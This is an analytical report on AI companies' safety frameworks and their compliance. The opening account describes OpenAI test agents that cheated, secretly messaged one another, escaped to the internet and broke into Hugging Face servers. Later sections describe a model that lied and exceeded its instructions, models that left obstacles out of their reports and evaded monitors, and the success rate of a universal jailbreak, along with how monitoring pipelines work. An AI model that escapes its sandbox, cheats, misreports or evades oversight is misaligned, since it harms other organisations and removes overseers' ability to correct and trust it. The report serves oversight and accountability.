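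The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. They were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

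Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and named its models on 21 July. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and taken a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face published its account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 28 July. The Stack reported other victims in an article headlined *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*.

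OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes warnings the company had missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call team advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. After finding that agents had taken control of the service, staff repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

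The people leading the July response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On the same day as OpenAI's report, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

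OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on most of its staff's coding agents and on many frontier training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

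### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests. It also said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

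Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had already told the Black Hat security conference that they were slowing testing while they improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later described its two-week pause in training as a response to the Hugging Face incident. So the slowdown seems to have started because of the breach rather than the threshold.

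OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August. The two-week pause had covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold while staff tried smaller ones. The company had separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, so that breaking into one system would not be enough to reach the rest. It moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first.

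OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored all work involving models' use of tools. It had focused on staff use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

The new monitors work in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, then pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. A capable agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, but that is far shorter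 than the roughly twelve days in July when agents had access to the internet before OpenAI began to contain them.

This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of a whole computing cluster, but it is still a large increase for a company short of chips.

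The slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier company holding back a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company was stopping development altogether.

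### Declaring Astra Critical

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying it could not rule out the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws during it. In tests led by experts, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system.

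The framework's definition refers to "many" such systems, but the evidence OpenAI described covers only a few. The company therefore seems to have interpreted the threshold cautiously, since a narrower reading would have let it classify Astra as only High.

The evidence that Astra would behave well was less conclusive. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July test and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal coding work, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

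These are large improvements, but a model that recognises a decoy may avoid it and still misbehave elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a later system card, describes GPT-6 Astra as a model that was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it.

At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI justified the release by citing the strength of its safeguards and did not invoke its exception for competitors' models.

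### One version cancelled, the next released

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. People expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

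Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Those faults matter more in a model designed to work for longer without supervision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

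OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors.

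Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High for self-improvement. He thought the company's extra precautions were worth something but would probably fail when they mattered most. He also argued that similar alignment scores were a bad sign, because he expects alignment to get harder and tests to become more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI's framework gives no alignment score that a model must reach, so readers can't tell from it why GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed. From what OpenAI has disclosed, it may be judging each model largely against earlier ones, since GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessors and GPT-6.2 was about the same. Judging models this way could let the standard slip over time. If OpenAI tolerated a 5% rise in the rate of serious misbehaviour with each release, the rate would be 63% higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

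### How OpenAI's actions compare with its framework

| What OpenAI did | What version 2 required | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tested hacking ability without the usual safeguards or reasoning monitors | Capability tests; at High, misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" | Did not foresee a test causing the harm |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the breach | No pause for a model below Critical | Went further |
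| Announced that it could not rule out Critical | Publication of test results for major deployments | Went further |
| Isolated and monitored Astra during development | Safeguards during development for a model expected to reach Critical | Required, but without a detailed standard |
| Monitored tests and training of less capable models | No specific rule | Went further |
| Restricted Astra's hacking abilities at release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | One way to comply |
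| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment | No pass mark for alignment | Used a standard from outside the framework |
| Tightened monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2 Astra | Security controls for High self-improvement; broader safeguards for Critical cyber | Partly required |

The most serious gap was in testing. At the High cyber threshold, OpenAI required misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment, so the requirement didn't cover tests. Yet the company has to measure a model's full hacking ability to find out which threshold it has reached, so the framework depends on tests that are themselves dangerous.

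It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Some training of Astra continued after 7 August, under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, or that the new controls were the safeguards the rule required.

When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it also said that the safeguards had to robustly prevent people from using Astra for serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. So by the time the halt rule clearly applied, OpenAI could argue that it had already met the condition for lifting the halt. Under Anthropic's old rule, a model counted as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. If OpenAI had followed that rule, the halt would have applied from 7 August.

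### Did the system work?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold sixteen months before Astra approached it, so staff knew what to test for. They announced their concern within a day, held back insecure work and strengthened the safeguards before release. The company accepted delays, restricted a valuable product and cancelled another. In June 2025, it had also acted before any comparable breach, announcing stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

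The sequence of events supports a less favorable reading. OpenAI began its main pause only after its models had broken into another company, and it had missed warnings for almost two months. It already had monitors that could probably have caught the problem but had not used them on the tests. Separately, OpenAI paused staff use of another new model only after incidents in which the model worked around safety controls.

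The breach also raises the question of whether the July research model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI evidently had not rated it Critical, since it called Astra its first model at that level. Yet agents using the July model had found unknown flaws in real systems and broken into them without human direction. Perhaps the model had reached Critical without OpenAI recognising it. More likely, a model can cause a serious breach without meeting OpenAI's definition, which requires attacks on hardened targets. The damage was also far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

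The framework probably mostly influenced how OpenAI assessed and released Astra, while the breach did more to change how it trains and tests its models. Nobody can know how much OpenAI would have slowed down over Astra's test results alone. The pause and the threshold finding came so close together that OpenAI gave both as reasons for its new safeguards.

OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, but still used the existing thresholds when it released GPT-6.2 in November. It has continued to add safeguards outside the framework. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes bringing in outside reviewers. In its November statement, OpenAI said the July incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, EconoTimes reported. A revised framework could make monitoring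 during tests mandatory and state how well aligned a model must be before release.

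## What an outsider can and cannot check

Anyone can check whether a company published a document it promised, and a skilled tester with access to a model can sometimes show that its safeguards fail. Checking most other promises in a safety framework requires records that only the company holds. This is true of nearly all the promises about internal use, where the frameworks are weakest.

### Three kinds of evidence

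| Promise | Evidence needed | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and explain changes to it | Public documents | Whether and when it appeared, and what changed |
| Publish a system card with a major model | Public documents | Whether and when it appeared, but not whether it is complete |
| Stop customers from getting dangerous help | Access to the model | That a safeguard can fail, but not that it always works |
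| Test a model before release | Company records | Only what the company reports |
| Protect the weights from theft | Company records | Very little, unless a theft becomes public |
| Have the right people approve a decision | Company records | Only what the company reports |

Outsiders can use public documents to check dates, but they still have to trust what the documents say. For example, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. The changes may well have been harmless, but the model card summary did not mention them. Google explained that it gives more detail in its full reports, and that it considered the earlier 3.0 Pro its last new flagship model for the purposes of its framework.

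Outsiders can check more directly when they have access to the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It found one that worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests when testers could try each request up to 200 times.

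If every attempt had the same chance of success, that result would mean a success rate of about 0.75% per attempt (1 − 0.9925²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78). Someone who tried a request ten times would then have a 93% chance of never getting past the safeguard. Breaking a safeguard is therefore more conclusive than failing to break it, because a tester who fails may have stopped too early.

A successful jailbreak doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards as a whole failed, because the company also relied on monitoring accounts and banning people who misused the model. An outsider can't easily test how quickly OpenAI's staff would notice a real attacker.

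For most of the remaining promises, the evidence is in company records, such as test logs, access lists, minutes of safety meetings and the date staff started using a model.

### Why internal use is the hardest to check

To check Google's promise to review high-risk internal uses in advance, an outsider would need to know when each use began and when Google's reviewers approved it. OpenAI's rule on "large-scale internal deployment" depends on how many agents its staff are running and what safeguards those agents have. Neither company routinely publishes any of this.

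Anthropic's 30-day rule for risky internal models ends in a public analysis, but outsiders can't tell whether it was published on time because they don't see the date of the decision that starts the 30 days. An analysis published on 10 May would be on time if Anthropic had made the decision on 10 April, but nine days late if it had made it on 1 April.

Access to the released model doesn't help outsiders much in checking how a company uses its models internally. The version customers get may have different safeguards and permissions from the one staff use, and outsiders cannot test a model that only staff can reach.

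Outsiders learn about a company's internal use of models mainly when the company discloses it, an employee talks, or something goes wrong outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in became public because the victim noticed it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such containment failures, and noted that the others may have had them too.

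A company's silence is only weak evidence that it had no incident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company had an incident of this kind last year, and that companies disclose 40% of their incidents. If the company says nothing, the chance that it had one falls only to about 38%.

Employees could report some of what outsiders cannot check, but the Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies in its 2026 index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy.

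Companies also have a reason to withhold information. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute when its outside tests took place relative to internal use, and it admitted that those tests had finished only after a period of broad use by staff. The institute then sensibly recommended that OpenAI assess these risks earlier, but companies that had said nothing about timing avoided the same criticism.

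### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The best-documented argument over an internal-use promise began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The system card, however, said that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level. OpenAI treated it as High because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that level.

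At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaint on 10 February. Since January, California had required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group was also alleging a breach of the law.

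OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version.

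The framework gives each side something to point to:

| Part of the framework | What it says | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards at High cyber | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Description of the danger at High cyber | A model might get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
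| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | A model with this ability that is High in any tracked area may need a report on misalignment safeguards | OpenAI's, weakly |
| Ways to show that a misaligned model is safe enough | One accepted argument is that the model cannot act autonomously | The Midas Project's |

The last row is the best evidence against OpenAI's reading. If the rule exempted models without autonomy, OpenAI would hardly need to list a lack of autonomy among the ways to satisfy it. The entry on long-range autonomy partly supports OpenAI's reading, since the entry would add little for cybersecurity if High hacking ability already triggered the same safeguards. But the entry would still matter for biology and self-improvement, where no such rule exists.

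On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. But the ambiguity predates the complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when version 2 came out in April 2025, described the safeguards as "probably" necessary at High cyber capability and noted that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI had ten months before the release to fix the wording.

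The two readings differ mostly in what OpenAI had to prove. Even on the Midas Project's reading, the company could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was safe because it lacked autonomy, but it would have had to do so in a formal Safeguards Report. On OpenAI's reading, the company did not have to write the report if it found that the model lacked autonomy.

Making the formal case would have been difficult. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and the indirect evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. But testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

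OpenAI could not have relied on its monitoring instead. It had been monitoring its staff's use of coding models for five months, but the monitors reviewed actions only after they happened. According to the system card, this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI had come close to admitting that it lacked the necessary safeguards.

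Outsiders still could not establish the basic facts. The rule covers large-scale internal deployment, so whether OpenAI broke it depends on how many staff were using the model, when they started, and whether that use counted as "large-scale", not on the release date. OpenAI has never defined "large-scale" and disclosed none of these details. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

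The Midas Project could bring a detailed complaint largely because OpenAI had explained its interpretation in a paragraph of the system card. Version 2 was still in force in November 2026, so OpenAI had not yet made the clarification it had promised in February.

### Promises kept and missed

Most of the other public disputes are about late or missing documents, because outsiders can see when a document appears.

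The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish a framework, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept their promise. It named Mistral, which had published no framework; xAI, which had published only a draft; and Meta, which had published a framework that the group thought fell short.

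xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version appeared in August, and by the end of the year most of the signatories had published a framework.

Google's dispute was about one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. When Fortune (2025) asked about this in April, Google said that it had tested the model before release. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after release. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the card did not mention outside testers until Google updated it on 28 April, and the update did not name them. Google published a longer report in late June.

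In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had earlier said that the institute received the model only after its public release, so the reply was accurate but did not show that the institute had tested the model before release.

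This disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. Google called the first public version a preview and said a fuller report would come with the final version. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because a dangerous model can do the same damage whether or not the company calls it a preview.

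OpenAI avoided a similar deadline by disputing a different word, "frontier." In April 2025, it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was "not a frontier model" and that OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. That is a defensible reason to spend less effort on testing, but outsiders who saw that there was no report could not determine whether OpenAI owed one.

OpenAI also promised in its 2023 framework that qualified outsiders would audit its test results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the company ignored this commitment. In version 2, OpenAI dropped the commitment and promised outside tests only if it decides that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

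Anthropic's lapses in 2024 included finishing tests three days late and some weak elicitation. The delay was much shorter than Google's, but outsiders could not have discovered these lapses themselves because the evidence was in Anthropic's own records.

This record is a poor guide to which company keeps its promises best. Reporters rarely cover a system card that arrives on time, as the one for GPT-5.3-Codex did, so the public disputes make missed deadlines for documents seem more common than they are. Broken promises about testing, security and internal use are probably underrepresented, because outsiders seldom learn of them. Anthropic's review of itself makes it look worse than a company that never did one, although the review is a reason to trust Anthropic more.

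### What indexes and trackers measure

Several groups try to use this scattered evidence to compare companies. The largest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence. Each graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

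Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

The index rewards openness partly by design. Its six areas count equally, so a company that raised its information-sharing grade from a D to a B would add about 0.33 to its overall score, even if it changed nothing else. That is more than the gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's overall scores. Openness deserves credit because it lets outsiders find mistakes, but it is not the same as safety.

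The institute gathered its evidence from public sources and a questionnaire, which only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned. It says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, and that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

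Asked in the survey how far they had put their frameworks into practice, Google DeepMind answered "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta answered "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Google may be ahead, or it may have made promises that are easier to carry out, or interpreted the question more generously. Readers cannot tell which without the companies' records, and the index's scoring cannot credit OpenAI for a frank answer.

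Other trackers are narrower in scope. METR lists which companies have published a framework, and the Midas Project compared what the Seoul signatories published with what they had promised. SaferAI scores the quality of the written frameworks, but not whether companies follow them. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch assessed companies' practices more broadly, but he had not updated it since September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

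Trackers need frequent updates to stay useful. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index on 3 June, five weeks before Anthropic's current policy took effect and before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident.

### Redactions and the case for secrecy

Companies may leave information out of the reports they publish. OpenAI says in its framework that it may redact or summarise test results and descriptions of safeguards, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The section on cyber safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card is a public summary of an internal report. The Safety Advisory Group had the full report when it decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders have less evidence for judging that decision than the group had.

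OpenAI said that the omitted material included information that attackers could use. This is a good reason to withhold some details, because publishing the exact requests that a monitor misses would show people how to get past it. But a company can publish how often a safeguard fails, which tells readers a good deal about it, without helping attackers much. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that its monitor caught about 78% of the dangerous requests and 89% of the dangerous answers on a deliberately difficult test. It also said that hired testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours of work on earlier models.

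Companies have the strongest commercial reason to keep training methods and the abilities of unreleased models secret, since competitors could copy the methods or change their own plans in response to the abilities. Much of this concern fades once a model is on sale and competitors can test it themselves, but it lasts longer for a model the company never releases.

Neither argument justifies withholding most of the facts that would help outsiders check promises about internal use. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing when staff began using a model, when the company finished testing it, or who approved its use. Competitors might infer how fast the company is working, but that information is usually months old by the time of release. Anthropic has already disclosed the day it began using Claude Mythos Preview internally.

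Companies could publish a short list of such dates with every system card and, after a delay, for models they never release. Outsiders could not verify the dates, but they could see whether a company reported testing a model before or after using it internally. Employees who knew the dates were wrong would have a specific false statement to report.

Redactions are harder for outsiders to judge because the company being assessed decides what to remove. The missing text could be instructions for an attack, a product plan or an embarrassing test result, and readers cannot tell which unless someone independent has seen the full report.

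## Outside reviewers with access to the companies

A reviewer who can read a company's internal records can answer questions that the public can't, such as when staff began using a model or what the company cut from a report. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators see far more than earlier ones did, but the companies still control how much of the evidence the public sees.

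### Three questions for a reviewer

If a company promises to test every model for hacking ability before staff use it widely, a reviewer can check whether it followed that procedure by comparing the test dates with the date wide use began. Checking whether the risk analysis is sound takes more skill, because the reviewer has to work out whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, because somebody has to weigh the chance of an attack against the model's benefits.

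A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. It might run every test on time but choose tests that would never reveal a danger, or analyse a risk correctly and then accept far too much of it. Reviewers have the least to go on when judging whether a risk is acceptable, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't say what probability of harm they will accept.

### How a compliance review would work

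*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could conduct a *compliance review*, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework. An *adequacy review* would instead assess whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, reduces the risk enough.

The reviewer could be an accounting firm, a consultancy, a law firm, a security auditor or a specialist AI evaluator. For a more ambitious review, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing one of the Big Four accounting firms with an evaluator such as METR, which employs one of the paper's co-authors. The pairing makes sense because it combines accountants' skill in checking records with evaluators' knowledge of what can go wrong when testing a model.

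The evidence the reviewer sees matters at least as much. Organisation charts can show that a safety committee exists, and internal reports can show what it is supposed to do. The reviewer would probably need minutes and interviews to find out whether the committee met before staff got a model. Checking promises about monitoring may require access to the monitoring system.

The reviewer then has to turn the framework into something checkable, for example by listing specific controls and seeing whether the company has put each one in place. For OpenAI's rule on "large-scale internal deployment", someone would have to decide how many agents count as large-scale. If a reviewer had done this before February 2026, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might have come up before the model's release.

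Reviewers can rarely check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company gave its agents new permissions 60 times in a year and skipped the required review three times. A reviewer who checked 10 of the 60 decisions at random would have a 57% chance of missing all three lapses. Checking 30 would cut that chance to 12%. These figures hold only if the reviewer picks the sample, because a company that picked it could leave out the lapses.

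The most limited review that Homewood and colleagues describe has little value for the public. The reviewer sees only documents about how the company plans to govern itself, and the company announces that a review took place but does not delay any actions. In the fullest version, the reviewer also examines technical systems, and the company publishes a summary every year and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

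Reviews can help even before any results are published. People tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit, and some tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, though others may censor themselves. Reviews could also show competitors whether a company's safeguards are real. That would be useful to OpenAI, which is allowed to lower its own safeguards only if it can confirm that another developer lacks comparable ones.

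An outside review involves fees and lawyers' time and interrupts staff, which is hardest on small companies. A careless review could also create false confidence. Security is a more serious concern, because a reviewer's notes may describe a company's defences or its training methods. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

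Attackers also target AI evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near-misses. Companies can reduce this danger by keeping documents in a secure room and logging which files each reviewer opens.

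### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's policy provides for a compliance review and a separate outside review of its Risk Reports. For the compliance review, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", and Anthropic doesn't promise to publish it. G42 has also committed to compliance reviews.

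Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report in only two situations. The first is when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its automated research threshold, and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far. The second is when the Trust asks for a review, a power it gained in April 2026. That review can be private.

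Anthropic's policy therefore does not require outside review of a heavily redacted report on a model that can help design new biological weapons, unless the model also crosses the research threshold or the Trust asks for one. In practice, Anthropic has sought more reviews than its policy requires.

In November the company announced that it had met the research threshold, which should make mandatory reviews more common. This isn't certain, because the rule depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold, and the announcement was about the company's overall rate of progress. However, the policy's table of safeguards lists external review among the measures for this threshold, which suggests that the next Risk Report should get one.

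When a review is mandatory, the reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, then comments on its evidence, its reasoning and the redactions in the public version. Anthropic asks for published comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report before the reviewer starts. A critical review could embarrass the company or persuade the board to step in, but it can't by itself delay a model. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust do theirs, and that it may later require this.

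### What METR's reviews found

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with a pilot in October 2025. These reviews cover evidence and reasoning, so they don't replace the yearly compliance review.

In the pilot, METR (2025) read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions and found the redactions justified on balance. For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in March 2026, METR read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It concluded that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

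METR was much more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing response to one question as a negative answer. METR wrote that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low.

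It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests. This is a useful correction, and Anthropic planned to change the report in response. But customers had already been using the model for about three months, so the review came too late to affect the release.

Reviewers of the August Risk Report found a difference between its public and private versions that no public reader could have noticed. In the public version, Anthropic reported a large speed-up in its research from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators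 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so a reader would want to know whether the company was just below it or well below it. METR could point this out only because it had access to the private report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Before these arrangements, outsiders often tested a nearly finished model through the same kind of connection customers use. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

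Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model also come too late. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and they show little about whether a company's monitors cover all internal use or how staff respond to an alert. To see these things, an evaluator has to be inside the company while the work is going on.

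In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

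On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
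| Subject | The risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Company's power over reports | Can require redactions but cannot veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

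The other two are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Between them, the four are to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI also has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and arranging conversations with employees.

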